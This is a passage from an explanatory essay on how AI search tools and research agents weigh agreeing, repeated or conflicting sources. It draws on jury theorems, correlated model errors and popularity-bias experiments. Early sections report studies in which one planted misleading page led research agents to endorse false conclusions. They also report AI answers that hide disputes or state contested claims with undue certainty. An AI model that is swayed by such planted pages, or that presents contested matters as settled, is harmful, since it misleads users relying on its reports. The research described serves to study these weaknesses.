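Wan and colleagues concluded that models relied too much on a passage's relevance to the question. The models they tested, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and an early version of Claude, have long since been replaced, and relevance predicted GPT-4's answers less well than those of the others. The passages also came without web addresses or dates, so the models could not judge the publisher. The result is best read as a finding about those older models, but newer research agents, which search repeatedly before writing a report,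 have a related weakness.

*DRNOISE* (2026) tests AI agents on questions whose answers lie in detailed records. It leaves the records in place and adds one plausible page that directly states a different answer. Accuracy fell by 48 points in one agent system running OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Repetition can't explain the drop, because there was only one misleading page. The agents could have checked that page against the records, but using its ready-made answer took less work.

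*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) reports a similar result for three research systems, including Google's Gemini Deep Research. One misleading document raised the average share of reports endorsing a false conclusion from 0% to 54.7%. The researchers wrote these documents to support particular conclusions and varied their style and signs of authority, so an ordinary mistaken web page might have less effect. As with the STRIVE papers, models consistently classed the documents as misleading when asked to examine them as a separate task, but the finished reports still often endorsed the false conclusions.

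### Reports that hide the disagreement

A model could tell the officer that the shopkeepers and the ambulance service disagree, rather than choose a side. But when Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered" to their tables, seven of the 13 models gave it a probability below 4%, even when the tables named no sources and there was no basis for choosing.

ConflictScore is a way to look for the same fault in longer answers. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, calculate it as follows:

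1. A language model splits the answer into separate claims.
2. It compares each claim with each source document and records whether the document supports the claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant.
3. The count score is the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts.
4. The ratio score takes, for each claim, the number of contradicting documents divided by the number that either support or contradict it, then averages the results.

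Lower scores are better. For example, a summary that says "The closure will delay ambulances" conflicts with some of the sources, while one that says "The shopkeepers expect delays, but the ambulance service does not" fits all of them.

Suppose the officer's report makes four claims. Seven pages support the claim about delays and two contradict it, a ratio of 0.22. One page supports a claim about lost trade and another contradicts it, a ratio of 0.5. No page contradicts the other two claims. The count score is 0.5 and the ratio score is 0.18. If the seven reprints counted as one document, the ratio score would rise to 0.29, because the dispute would look less one-sided. Repetition therefore distorts ConflictScore too. The score also gives an unreliable page the same weight as a careful one.

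Liu, Halfaker and colleagues had three models each write 100 short reports from conflicting passages in ConflictingQA. The count scores were 0.51 for GPT-5.4-Mini, 0.53 for GPT-5.4-Nano and 0.54 for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, so about half the claims had documents on both sides. Telling the models to hedge and acknowledge conflicts lowered the scores by only 0.01 to 0.02. More detailed instructions did no better overall, and Qwen's score rose to 0.56.

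GPT-5.4-Mini's ratio score was 0.15. Dividing that by its count score implies that, for an average disputed claim, at most 28% of the documents that took a position contradicted it. So the reports tended to state what most of the relevant documents supported. Some of this tendency comes from the scoring, which counts a document that supports only part of a claim as supporting the claim.

The count scores probably exaggerate how much disagreement the reports hid. If one sentence in a report reads "The shopkeepers expect delays" and the next reads "The ambulance service expects none", the first step may treat these as two one-sided claims and mark both as conflicts. The researchers think this may explain why the detailed instructions, which told models to attribute information to its source, didn't help.

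The scores can still be useful as feedback. On a test of common misconceptions, the researchers told models which of their claims had conflicting sources and let them answer again. The models' accuracy was 0.8 to 2.2 points higher than when they were instructed to use evidence carefully. In one failed correction, a model had correctly answered that only importing and selling chewing gum are illegal in Singapore, then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages contradicted it.

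### What live search products use

Two audits of AI search show which sources reach the answer in practice. The 11,000 queries that Huang and colleagues ran were mostly requests for facts, so they show general habits in using sources better than they show how a dispute gets settled. Wikipedia was the most cited site in GPT-4o-mini with web search, in Google's AI Overviews and in ordinary Google results. Beyond that, the systems differed:

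| Share of citations | GPT-4o-mini with search | AI Overviews | Ordinary Google results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedias and reference sites | 27.3% | about 10% | about 10% |
| News | 7.2% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Social media and forums | 0.1% | 8.5% | 13.4% |

An answer can cite a page but make little use of it. Huang and colleagues also estimated how fully each answer covered its cited sources. In AI Overviews, coverage of Wikipedia was 5.4 points above the average for the sources of the same answer, while coverage of forums and social media was 22.1 points below it. Coverage of government pages was also below average, by 3.5 points in AI Overviews and 4.2 in GPT-4o-mini's answers. A reader who sees a Reddit link under an overview may therefore overestimate how much Reddit users' experiences shaped the text.

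Length may explain part of this, since Wikipedia articles are often long and forum posts are often short. In AI Overviews, sources under 200 words were 17.7 points below average, and those over 800 words were 4.6 points above it. The researchers report the effects of length and site type separately. Pages with a negative tone were also under-used, by 13.8 points, which could matter to the officer if the warnings about ambulances sounded angrier than the case for closure.

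The answers also sounded more certain. Tentative words were 60% rarer in AI Overviews than in GPT-4o-mini's unaided answers. Words expressing certainty were also rarer, but by less, so the balance shifted towards certainty. Some of that shift may be justified, since a model that has just read a page has less reason to hedge than one answering from memory. The audit compared systems with one another, so it can't show how often answers dropped hedges that were in their sources.

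*How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, presented at the SIGIR conference on information retrieval in July 2026, suggests that AI search does not always favor established institutions. In December 2025, the researchers put 11,500 queries to Google Search, AI Overviews and the chatbot model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The top result in ordinary search came from one of the 1,000 most popular websites for 52.7% of queries, compared with 40.0% for the first source in AI Overviews and 32.6% for the first source in Gemini. Both AI systems were also less likely than ordinary search to use government and educational sites, and more likely to use Google's own sites, such as YouTube.

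Publishers' own decisions account for part of the shift. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including Reuters, the BBC and *Nature*, that block Google from using their pages for this purpose. AI Overviews also cited sites with this block less often, although the block does not apply to AI Overviews.

The study also included 1,000 debate questions, such as whether the military should use robots. On these questions, 33.4% of AI Overviews opened with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers. Some went on to present both sides, but a reader who stopped after the first sentence would not know that there was a dispute. In another case, an overview named Jake Paul as the winner of a boxing match that had not yet happened. It cited several sources, but the only one that said Paul had won was a post from a satirical sports account, which answered the question but was otherwise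 a poor source.

Neither audit shows whether these products favour the majority view among their sources, because neither recorded how many pages took each side. The products most clearly favour encyclopedias, especially Wikipedia, but not institutions in general, since the share of government pages falls in both audits. Relying on Wikipedia may still favour a majority view indirectly. Because of Wikipedia's "due weight" rule, an answer based on its articles will tend to repeat what most reliable publications say, even if most of the other pages retrieved say something else.

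## When agreement among sources is evidence of truth

Agreement among sources is often good evidence. If nine neighbours separately find that a bridge is closed, it almost certainly is, and an AI system that reports their majority view as fact has made no mistake. The case for trusting a majority rests on three premises:

1. Each source is right more often than it is wrong.
2. The sources err independently, so one source's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.
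3. The question has a right answer.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out what follows if all three conditions hold. His theorem covers majority votes on questions with two possible answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes it as the first and simplest jury theorem.

Suppose three sources are each independently right 60% of the time. The chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432, because any of the three could be the wrong one. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. This rises to about 75% with 11 sources and about 98% with 101. On average, about 61 of the 101 will be right, and the number seldom falls below the 51 needed for a majority.

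If each source is right only 40% of the time, the effect reverses, and a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) reports a similar result for art professionals who estimated the prices of 20th-century works. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The professionals knew that most art is cheap, which is a sensible starting point for an unfamiliar work, but a vote counts that shared knowledge once for every voter.

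The third premise, that one option is objectively correct, is easy to overlook. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, call it the main metaphysical assumption behind such theorems. Whether closing the council's street would delay ambulances has a correct answer, but whether the council should close it depends partly on values. On the second question, the theorem gives no reason to think that the minority is mistaken.

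### How much a copy is worth

Suppose nine websites copy one press release predicting delays, while three ambulance crews time the drive on separate days and find none. For simplicity, assume that the press release and each crew's test have a 60% chance of being right, and that delay and no delay seemed equally likely beforehand. Each independent source then multiplies the odds for its answer by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

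Counting the nine copies as nine sources gives odds of 1.5⁹ to 1.5³, or about 11 to 1, which is a 92% chance of delay. Counting them as one source gives odds of 1.5 to 1.5³, which is a 31% chance. The conclusion from the same twelve pages therefore depends on how the copies are counted, and the experiments with repeated text suggest that language models often reach the wrong one. A reprint adds some evidence if the website checked the claim first, but many websites don't.

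Most sources are neither copies nor fully independent. A rough formula gives the number of independent sources that *n* partly dependent ones are worth:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two sources' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. The nine copies have a ρ of 1 and count as one source, while the three tests, if they are independent, have a ρ of 0 and count as three. With a ρ of 0.2, a hundred sources count as about five, and so do a thousand, because the formula's result never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 5 in this case.

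*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the effective number from the variance of the average vote. If each vote has variance *v*, the average of *n* independent votes has variance *v*/*n*. A correlation of ρ between votes adds a term for every pair of sources, which raises the variance to *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. The effective number is the number of independent votes whose average would have this same variance.

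Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that the premise that sources are independent is in basic tension with the premise that they are competent. Sources that never communicate can still share misleading evidence, such as an old map that shows the wrong street width. One way to restore independence is to consider each question separately, along with the evidence available on it. But on some questions that evidence will be misleading, and most sources will be wrong.

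Suppose, for example, that on 80% of questions the evidence is good and each source is right 70% of the time, while on the other 20% the evidence is misleading and each source is right 20% of the time. Overall, each source is right 60% of the time, as before. A majority of 11 sources is right on about 74% of questions and a majority of 101 on about 80%, but adding more sources won't raise that further. This fits Dietrich and Spiekermann's conclusion that larger groups are more reliable, but that the idea that huge groups are infallible comes from unjustified premises.

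The same case shows how rough the formula is. The errors have a correlation of about 0.17, so the 101 sources have an effective number of about six. About six independent sources would give a correct majority about 70% of the time, not 80%. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) makes the underlying point that the formula describes averaging errors rather than taking a majority vote.

### Why counting studies misleads

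Counting how many scientific studies found an effect, a practice called vote counting, can strongly favor the wrong answer even when separate teams collected separate data.

Suppose a drug works, but each study is so small that it has only a 30% chance of producing a statistically significant result. Most studies will then find no significant effect. With 11 studies, the chance that a majority detects the effect is about 8%. With 101 studies, it is below one in 10,000. Going by the majority of studies therefore becomes more likely to give the wrong answer as studies are added, just as a majority vote does when each voter is right less than half the time.

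It is a mistake to count a finding of "no significant effect" as a vote for "no effect". If a drug did nothing, only about 5% of studies would reach significance by chance under the usual threshold. Thirty positive studies in a hundred would therefore be strong evidence that the drug does something, even though the other seventy found no significant effect.

Pooling the measurements avoids the problem. If ten such studies all measured the same thing equally well, combining their data would detect the effect more than 99% of the time, whereas a majority of the ten would detect it only about 5% of the time. Meta-analysis is based on this idea, and it also gives large studies more weight than small ones.

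Selective publication can produce a misleading majority. Suppose that a drug is useless and 100 teams test it. About five will get a significant result by chance. If all five publish but only three of the other 95 teams do, the published studies will favour the drug by five to three. Pooling them won't correct this, because the other 92 studies are left out.

### Tools that display agreement

The Consensus Meter in Consensus, an AI search tool for academic papers, comes close to vote counting. It sorts papers into "yes", "possibly", "mixed" and "no" and shows the percentage in each group. According to Oregon State University Libraries, the meter needs a yes-or-no question and at least five relevant papers. A guide from Clarkson University (2026) suggests "Does caffeine improve memory?" as an example question.

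Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, asked Consensus Pro whether chess training improves children's academic performance (Tay, 2025, *Access to Consensus Pro via SMU Libraries*). Seven papers found that it does, two found that it possibly does, four had mixed results and four found that it does not. None of the seven was a randomised trial, systematic review or meta-analysis, and the studies of those types were among the more negative. Although more papers found a benefit than any other result, Tay concluded that the evidence as a whole pointed to no causal effect.

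A reader could notice this only because Consensus shows some information about study quality next to the tally. In a longer review, *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus*, Tay credits the company for this but warns that the information is crude. An AI model assigns the study types and can get them wrong, and a randomised trial can be badly run. The meter gives a study of 50 people the same weight as one of 5,000, and a tiny effect the same weight as a large one.

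The meter's result also depends on which papers are counted. The tool ranks papers partly by citation count, recency and the journal's reputation, then summarises at most 10, 20 or 50 of them, depending on the setting. Tay points out that older papers with positive findings often have more citations than the newer papers that refute them. For most paywalled research, the tool uses only titles and abstracts. Tay recommends treating the meter as a way to start exploring a literature, which seems right, since a reader can at least use a lopsided or divided result to decide what to look into.

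In August 2022, Google announced a different kind of check for featured snippets, the boxed extracts that appear above some search results. Some snippets have a short answer in larger type, such as "8 and ⅓ minutes" for how long sunlight takes to reach the Earth. Google began checking whether other high-quality sources agreed with these short answers, even if they used different words. The company said this had meaningfully improved the answers, but gave no figures.

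Limiting the comparison to high-quality sources makes the first premise more plausible. It does less to ensure that the sources are independent, because ten reputable sites may have taken a number from the same reference book. Google did not say whether its check accounts for such shared origins.

In the same announcement, Google gave an example of a question with no right answer, "when did snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln", to which its search engine had responded with the correct date of Lincoln's assassination. Good sources all agree on that date, so a check for agreement would not have caught the false premise. Google trained its systems separately to recognise such questions, and reported showing 40% fewer snippets in these cases.

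### Answers that are more popular than expected

The drug example suggests that a vote is more informative when one knows what result to expect. Thirty positive studies in a hundred are a minority, but they are far more than a useless drug would produce. Prelec and colleagues built a voting method on a similar idea. They asked people to answer a question and to predict how others would answer, then picked the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that got more votes than people had predicted.

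Their main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, probably because they knew Philadelphia is a large, historic city in the state. The capital is Harrisburg. People who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree with them, while those who said no expected to be outnumbered. Fewer people said yes than respondents had predicted on average, so the correct answer, "no", was surprisingly popular.

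To see why this can work, suppose 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would if it were. People know these two percentages but not which situation they are in, so they predict a yes vote somewhere between the two. Because Philadelphia is not the capital, the actual yes vote is 60%, which is lower than people predicted. A majority vote would give "yes" in both situations.

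Weighting votes by confidence seems a simpler solution, but in the real survey, people on both sides were about equally confident. Prelec and colleagues also proved that confidence cannot solve the problem in general. They constructed idealised versions of the Philadelphia question and of a second one, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). The average predictions in this table follow from their numbers:

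| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | no | yes |

The votes and confidence levels are identical, so no method that uses only those could get both questions right. The predictions distinguish them.

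In tests with 490 questions, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It cut errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted close votes and the method had few chances to overrule the majority. For the artworks, it lowered the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50% to about 25%. The method still depends on what people know, so if the evidence available to everyone is misleading, it will find the answer that best fits that evidence.

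An AI system that summarises web pages can't apply the method directly, because web pages rarely include predictions of what other pages will say. Goel (2023) adapted the idea to a single language model's probabilities in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*. This version raised accuracy by up to 24 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but did not help on every kind of question. The models tested, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, are very old.

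### Models that make the same mistakes

Different AI models often make the same mistakes, so asking several of them the same question does not provide fully independent sources. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

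Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A user who picks the best model from each of three companies may therefore get answers that are less independent than the user would expect.

Comparing models' shared errors with random choice makes their agreement look more surprising than it is, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well. Answer keys also contain mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got "wrong", including seven on which at least 36 chose the same answer. Some of that agreement arose because the test was flawed, and in those cases the models' shared answer may have been better than the key's.

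*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven developers. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, an unlimited number of models would count as only about 2.6.

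The majority of the nine models was right on 72.0% of the pairs. Kohli estimated that it would have been right on about 94% if the models had erred independently, allowing for some pairs being harder than others. The best single model scored 71.8%, so adding the other eight barely improved accuracy. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Unanimity is therefore useful evidence, but much weaker than it would be if the votes were independent, when it would make the answer nearly certain.

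The test counted an answer as correct if most of 100 human annotators had chosen it, and Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which the annotators disagreed. Some of the models' shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings that most annotators did not favour. In that case the models made fewer real mistakes, but their answers were still no more independent of one another.

Results from other panels are similar. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 AI judges to check product labels for online shops and found that they were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family of models and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a model from a new family helped more than adding another from the same family. The panel still outperformed every individual judge, so a low effective number of votes doesn't make voting useless.

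Some measurements exaggerate the dependence among models. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models' votes are worth roughly 1.6 independent evaluations. But it measured the correlation between the models' answers, not between their errors. Five perfect models would always agree, so this measure would count them as one.

Some researchers nevertheless recommend using the majority answer when nothing better is available. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) proposes using the most common label from eleven models as a stand-in for the correct one. It argues that a simple vote is easy to understand, needs no training data, and outperformed more complex statistical methods in earlier studies with 10 to 20 fairly good annotators. Kohli's results partly support this, since more complex methods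 closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy that independent voting would achieve.

If most of the eleven models share an error, it becomes part of the answer key, and any other model that makes the same error will look more accurate than it is. Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used one model's answers to mark another's. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the marker, especially those from the same company as the marker.

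### Finding a correct minority answer

If models share errors, some correct answers will be outvoted. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which three small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic debated 1,754 questions. Each model answered alone, then saw the others' answers and could revise its own in two further rounds. At the end, the models were split two to one on 39.1% of the questions, and the minority was right in 25.5% of those cases. The minority's accuracy ranged from 14% on a test of what pronouns refer to, to 47% on a test of common sense.

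The majority was still right more often than the minority. The researchers calculated that always siding with the minority would have lowered accuracy by 19.2 percentage points. Their calculation assumes the majority was right whenever the minority was wrong, so it overstates the loss if both sides were sometimes wrong at the same time.

Knowing when to overrule the majority is hard. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to decide from transcripts of the debates, it correctly sided with the minority 70 times but wrongly overruled the majority 94 times, for a net loss of 1.4 points. They then trained a simple statistical model on features of each debate, such as how many endorsements each side's reasoning received and whether anyone had switched sides without giving a reason. It made 39 correct reversals and nine incorrect ones, for a net gain of 1.7 points. This gain may be slightly overstated,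 because the researchers chose how cautious the model should be on each test using the same questions on which they report results.

The surprisingly popular rule has done less well with AI models than with people. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) simulated four models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time on two-option questions. Majority voting was right 85.1% of the time and the surprisingly popular rule 79.9%. They also proved that, if models err independently, majority voting gives the right answer a larger average lead than the surprisingly popular rule does. They attribute this to capable models having less of the shared bias that the rule was designed to correct.

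That explanation is hard to reconcile with the measurements of shared errors, and the comparison leaves out what makes the rule work on the Philadelphia question. Ai and colleagues estimated the models' predictions of one another's answers instead of asking for them. They based the estimates on how often the models agreed across all the questions, with the options in random order, so the estimates can't reflect that one particular wrong answer is a popular mistake. The result is a good reason not to use this version of the rule, but it doesn't show how well models could predict each other's errors on a given question.

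Giving better models more weight was more successful. With two options and independent errors, the best possible weight for a model that is right with probability *x* is

log(*x* / (1 − *x*))

The four simulated models get weights of 0.41, 0.85, 1.39 and 2.20, so the best model's answer wins unless the other three all disagree with it. This weighting was right 91.4% of the time, compared with 90.3% for the best model alone.

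Nobody knows how accurate the models are on questions without an answer key, so Ai and colleagues estimated accuracy from patterns of agreement. With four real models, their method beat majority voting by 0.5 to 1.5 points on three sets of questions. It helped more where at least two models had chosen the same wrong answer, raising accuracy from 17.2% to 24.8%. It still failed on three-quarters of those questions, because no weighting can do much when most of the votes are wrong.

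Voting among repeated answers from one model has the same limitation. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) collected 128 answers to each question from a small model and divided them into 16 groups. Groups whose members disagreed passed some of their vote to groups with similar reasoning, which raised accuracy from 40.7% to 42.2%. Always choosing the right answer when at least one group had it would have raised accuracy to only 44.7%.

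Larger gains have come from reading the reasoning behind each answer. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained a small model to review eight attempts at a competition maths problem and write a final solution, rewarding it for correct answers. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a single attempt was right 35.7% of the time, a majority vote 45.9%, and the trained model 50.0%. The model helped most when even the most common answer had few votes.

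When the researchers trained the model only on problems where the majority was wrong, it did no better than voting did on the 2025 exam, and worse on the 2024 one. It also needed training problems where the majority was right.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that arranges several models' reasoning as a tree that branches where their steps begin to differ. An AI auditor compares the steps just after each split and decides which branch has better support. The researchers trained the auditor on examples in which the number of models behind a branch did not indicate whether it was correct. On two sets of maths problems, it chose the correct answer in 65% and 82% of the cases in which only a minority of models was right. Across all the main tests, it beat majority voting by about 3.2 points.

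These methods work best where an error is visible in the reasoning. The statistical model trained on debates likewise did best on school arithmetic, where all 11 of its reversals were correct, and gained little on common-sense questions. The twelve pages about ambulance delays are harder to judge this way, because the reasoning in a press release can be sound even when it relies on a journey time that nobody measured.

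## When popularity is a sign of quality

People who choose a song, a toaster or a research paper can often see what others have chosen, so their choices lack the independence that the jury theorem requires. A song may have many downloads because most listeners liked it, or because a few people happened to click on it first and the rest followed. Popularity is good evidence of quality in the first case and almost none in the second, but both can produce the same download count.

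### What counts as quality

A tester can measure a bicycle lock's quality with a saw, but songs have no equivalent test, so researchers often define their quality by what people choose when they can't see one another's choices. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among listeners who saw no download counts. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (Van de Rijt, 2019) calls one option better than another if at least half of people would pick it without knowing how popular it was.

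By these definitions, quality is a kind of popularity. A jazz recording that a tenth of listeners adore and the rest skip would have low quality, and a ranking that put it near the bottom would be correct. The experiments can therefore show whether seeing other people's choices distorts the majority's taste, but not whether that taste suits a particular listener. Products and papers can be checked in other ways, for example by a laboratory test or a repeat of the original study, but these checks cover only part of what makes something worth choosing.

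### Early luck in a simulated market

Ciampaglia, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, simulated a market of 1,000 items. Each item has a random quality between 0 and 1, and all start equally popular. Users arrive one at a time:

1. With probability β, the user picks by popularity. The item that users have chosen most often has rank 1, and an item at rank *r* has a chance proportional to *r*^(−α).
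2. Otherwise, the user picks by quality, and an item of quality *q* has a chance proportional to *q*.
3. The chosen item's popularity goes up by one, which may change the ranking.

So β sets how often users rely on popularity, and α sets how strongly those choices stick to the top ranks. If β is 0, each item's share of the choices is proportional to its quality, and the average quality of what users choose is

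(average of *q*²) / (average of *q*) = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3

If β is 1, quality plays no part and the average is 1/2.

Picking by quality gets only 2/3 because these users are poor judges, who choose an item of quality 0.5 half as often as one of quality 1. A popularity ranking pools many such weak judgements, so following it can work better than judging alone. The formula implies these results for popularity picks if the ranking already matched quality perfectly:

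| α | Share of popularity picks that go to the top item | Average quality of popularity picks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.66 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.87 |
| 2 | 61% | 0.995 |

When α is 0.5 or less, even a perfect ranking doesn't improve on 2/3, because users who pick by popularity choose low-ranked items too often. When α is 2, a perfect ranking would be almost ideal, but chance determines the initial ranking. Whichever item gets ahead early receives most of the popularity picks and stays ahead.

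In simulations of 100 million choices each, relying on popularity helped only at intermediate values of α. Near α = 1, average quality was highest when β was about 0.3. With α below 1, or as high as 3, any reliance on popularity tended to lower average quality. An earlier version of the work (Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2017) used a million choices per run and put the best β at about 0.4. Both versions showed a benefit near α = 1, but only the earlier one showed that a little popularity bias also helped at α = 3.

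### Users who can compare

Users in that model never compare items. In *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets*, Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues (2022) assume that each user sees *K* items, selected by the same rule, *r*^(−α), and always picks the best of them. They ask how large *K* must be for the best item to end up as the most popular, whatever happened early on.

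If α is 0, popularity doesn't influence what users see, and inspecting two items is enough. With a mild popularity bias, an α of about 0.5, users of a video service with 100 films would have to inspect at least nine.

To see why two is too few, suppose the second-best film is in the lead and the best film is second. A user who saw both would choose the best film, but a user who inspects two of 100 films rarely sees both. When one of the leaders appears, it is usually beside a worse film and wins, and the second-best film appears more often because it is ahead. Under the model's rule, the second-best film wins about 10% of all choices and the best film about 7.5%, so the wrong order persists. When α is well above 1, the two leaders often appear together and the better one wins, but that film then takes most of the market.

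Gaeta and colleagues call the range from just above 0 up to 1 harmful, although it includes the point where Ciampaglia and colleagues found that popularity helps. The results are compatible because swapping the best film with the second best hardly changes the average quality of what people watch. But the swap matters a great deal to the makers of the best film and to anyone who reads the chart as a ranking of merit.

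Some users simply pick the most popular item. If half or more do that, the others can't guarantee that the best item leads, however carefully they choose. Even a few such users can keep the best item from leading. With 100 films, an α of 0 and careful users who inspect two films each, the second-best film can stay on top if more than about one user in 5,000 always picks the most popular film.

### The Music Lab

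Salganik and colleagues tested the role of luck by running the same music market several times. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to any song, rate it and then download it. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others each entered one of eight separate "worlds", which all started with zero downloads, and also saw how many times earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song.

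In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, people who saw the counts saw the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. The table gives the results reported in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012). The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when all songs have equal shares of the downloads, to 1.

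| | Grid, counts hidden | Grid, counts shown | Column, counts hidden | Column, counts shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Average difference in a song's share between worlds or groups | 0.5 points | 0.8 points | 0.4 points | 1.3 points |

The average song's share was only 2.1%, so a difference of 1.3 points is large. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The ranked column changed both the songs' positions and the prominence of the counts, so the stronger effect there doesn't show the effect of the counts alone.

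Krumme and colleagues found that the counts affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. This makes popularity useful, because listeners can't try everything. When the researchers used a simulation to extend the second experiment from about 2,500 listens to 100,000, downloads per 100 listens rose from 39 to 51, so more of the listening went to songs people liked. Inequality also rose, and each song's share still differed between simulated worlds.

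Van de Rijt reanalyzed the original data, comparing the first half of the downloads in each world with the second half. In 15 of the 16 worlds, the later ranking was closer to the ranking by quality. In the grid experiment, the average correlation with quality rose from 0.63 to 0.78, and a similar number of downloads by people who saw no counts would give 0.79. In the column experiment, where popular songs also had the best positions, it rose from 0.57 to 0.66, compared with 0.75 for people who saw no counts. Much of the effect of early luck had therefore disappeared by the end of the experiments, though less of it in the column experiment.

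### A false start

For *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts ran an experiment with 12,207 participants, again using 48 songs. After a start-up period, they deceived participants in two worlds about what was popular by inverting the download counts, so that the least popular song appeared at the top with the highest count and the most popular one at the bottom with the lowest.

For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs recovered, and people in the worlds with swapped counts downloaded fewer songs overall. Van de Rijt puts more weight on the recovery. In 20 of the 24 pairs of songs with swapped counts, the worse song had received the false lead, and all 20 of those leads shrank. Later participants downloaded the song that had fallen from first place to last slightly more often than the song that replaced it in one world (75 downloads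 to 74) and far more often in the other (99 to 58). The experiment ended too early to show whether the middling songs would recover too.

An undeserved lead lasts only if later choosers favour the leader at least as strongly as earlier ones did. Van de Rijt gives the example of an option that 15% of people would choose unprompted but 95% of the first choosers happened to pick. If later choosers give equal weight to their own taste and to earlier choices, 55% of them will pick it. That is still a majority, but it lowers the option's overall share, so the next group sees a smaller lead and shrinks it further.

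Van de Rijt asked 5,068 people to choose between two options in each of seven pairs, including wallpapers, pieces of music and fictional election candidates. People who saw no counts of earlier choices chose the less popular option of each pair between 31% and 41% of the time. Other participants saw a false count that gave this weaker option about 93% of earlier choices. The weaker option received about half of the first 100 choices, depending on the question, but by the end the better option had a majority in all seven pairs.

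### A single early vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, tested how much one vote affects later votes on a real news forum similar to Reddit. Over five months they randomly gave some of 101,281 new comments a fake up-vote and others a fake down-vote, and left the rest alone. According to MIT News, the next person to see a comment with a fake up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up, and its final rating was 25% higher on average.

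The fake down-votes had no such lasting effect. They attracted further down-votes but even more up-votes, as if readers were correcting an unfair score, and the net difference from untouched comments was not statistically significant. Fake up-votes led to more up-votes on comments about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics or IT.

An early upvote could raise a score by attracting more people who would have voted up anyway, or by changing how people vote. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, says that the team found little evidence of the first effect and clear signs of the second. So a high score may partly result from the first vote. This matters for tools such as Reddit Answers, which Goyal and colleagues found to favour already prominent comments.

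A 25% boost does not make scores meaningless, however. Gaeta and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Stoddard, who estimated how many votes articles on Reddit and Hacker News would have received if the sites had shown them all equally. The actual scores were a fairly good guide to those estimates. More early support may also matter less once an item has some. Van de Rijt describes an experiment on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, in which researchers gave some campaigns four donations. Those campaigns later attracted about eight times as many donations as campaigns given none, but only about twice as many as campaigns given one, and the second difference could be due to chance.

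### Star ratings and laboratory tests

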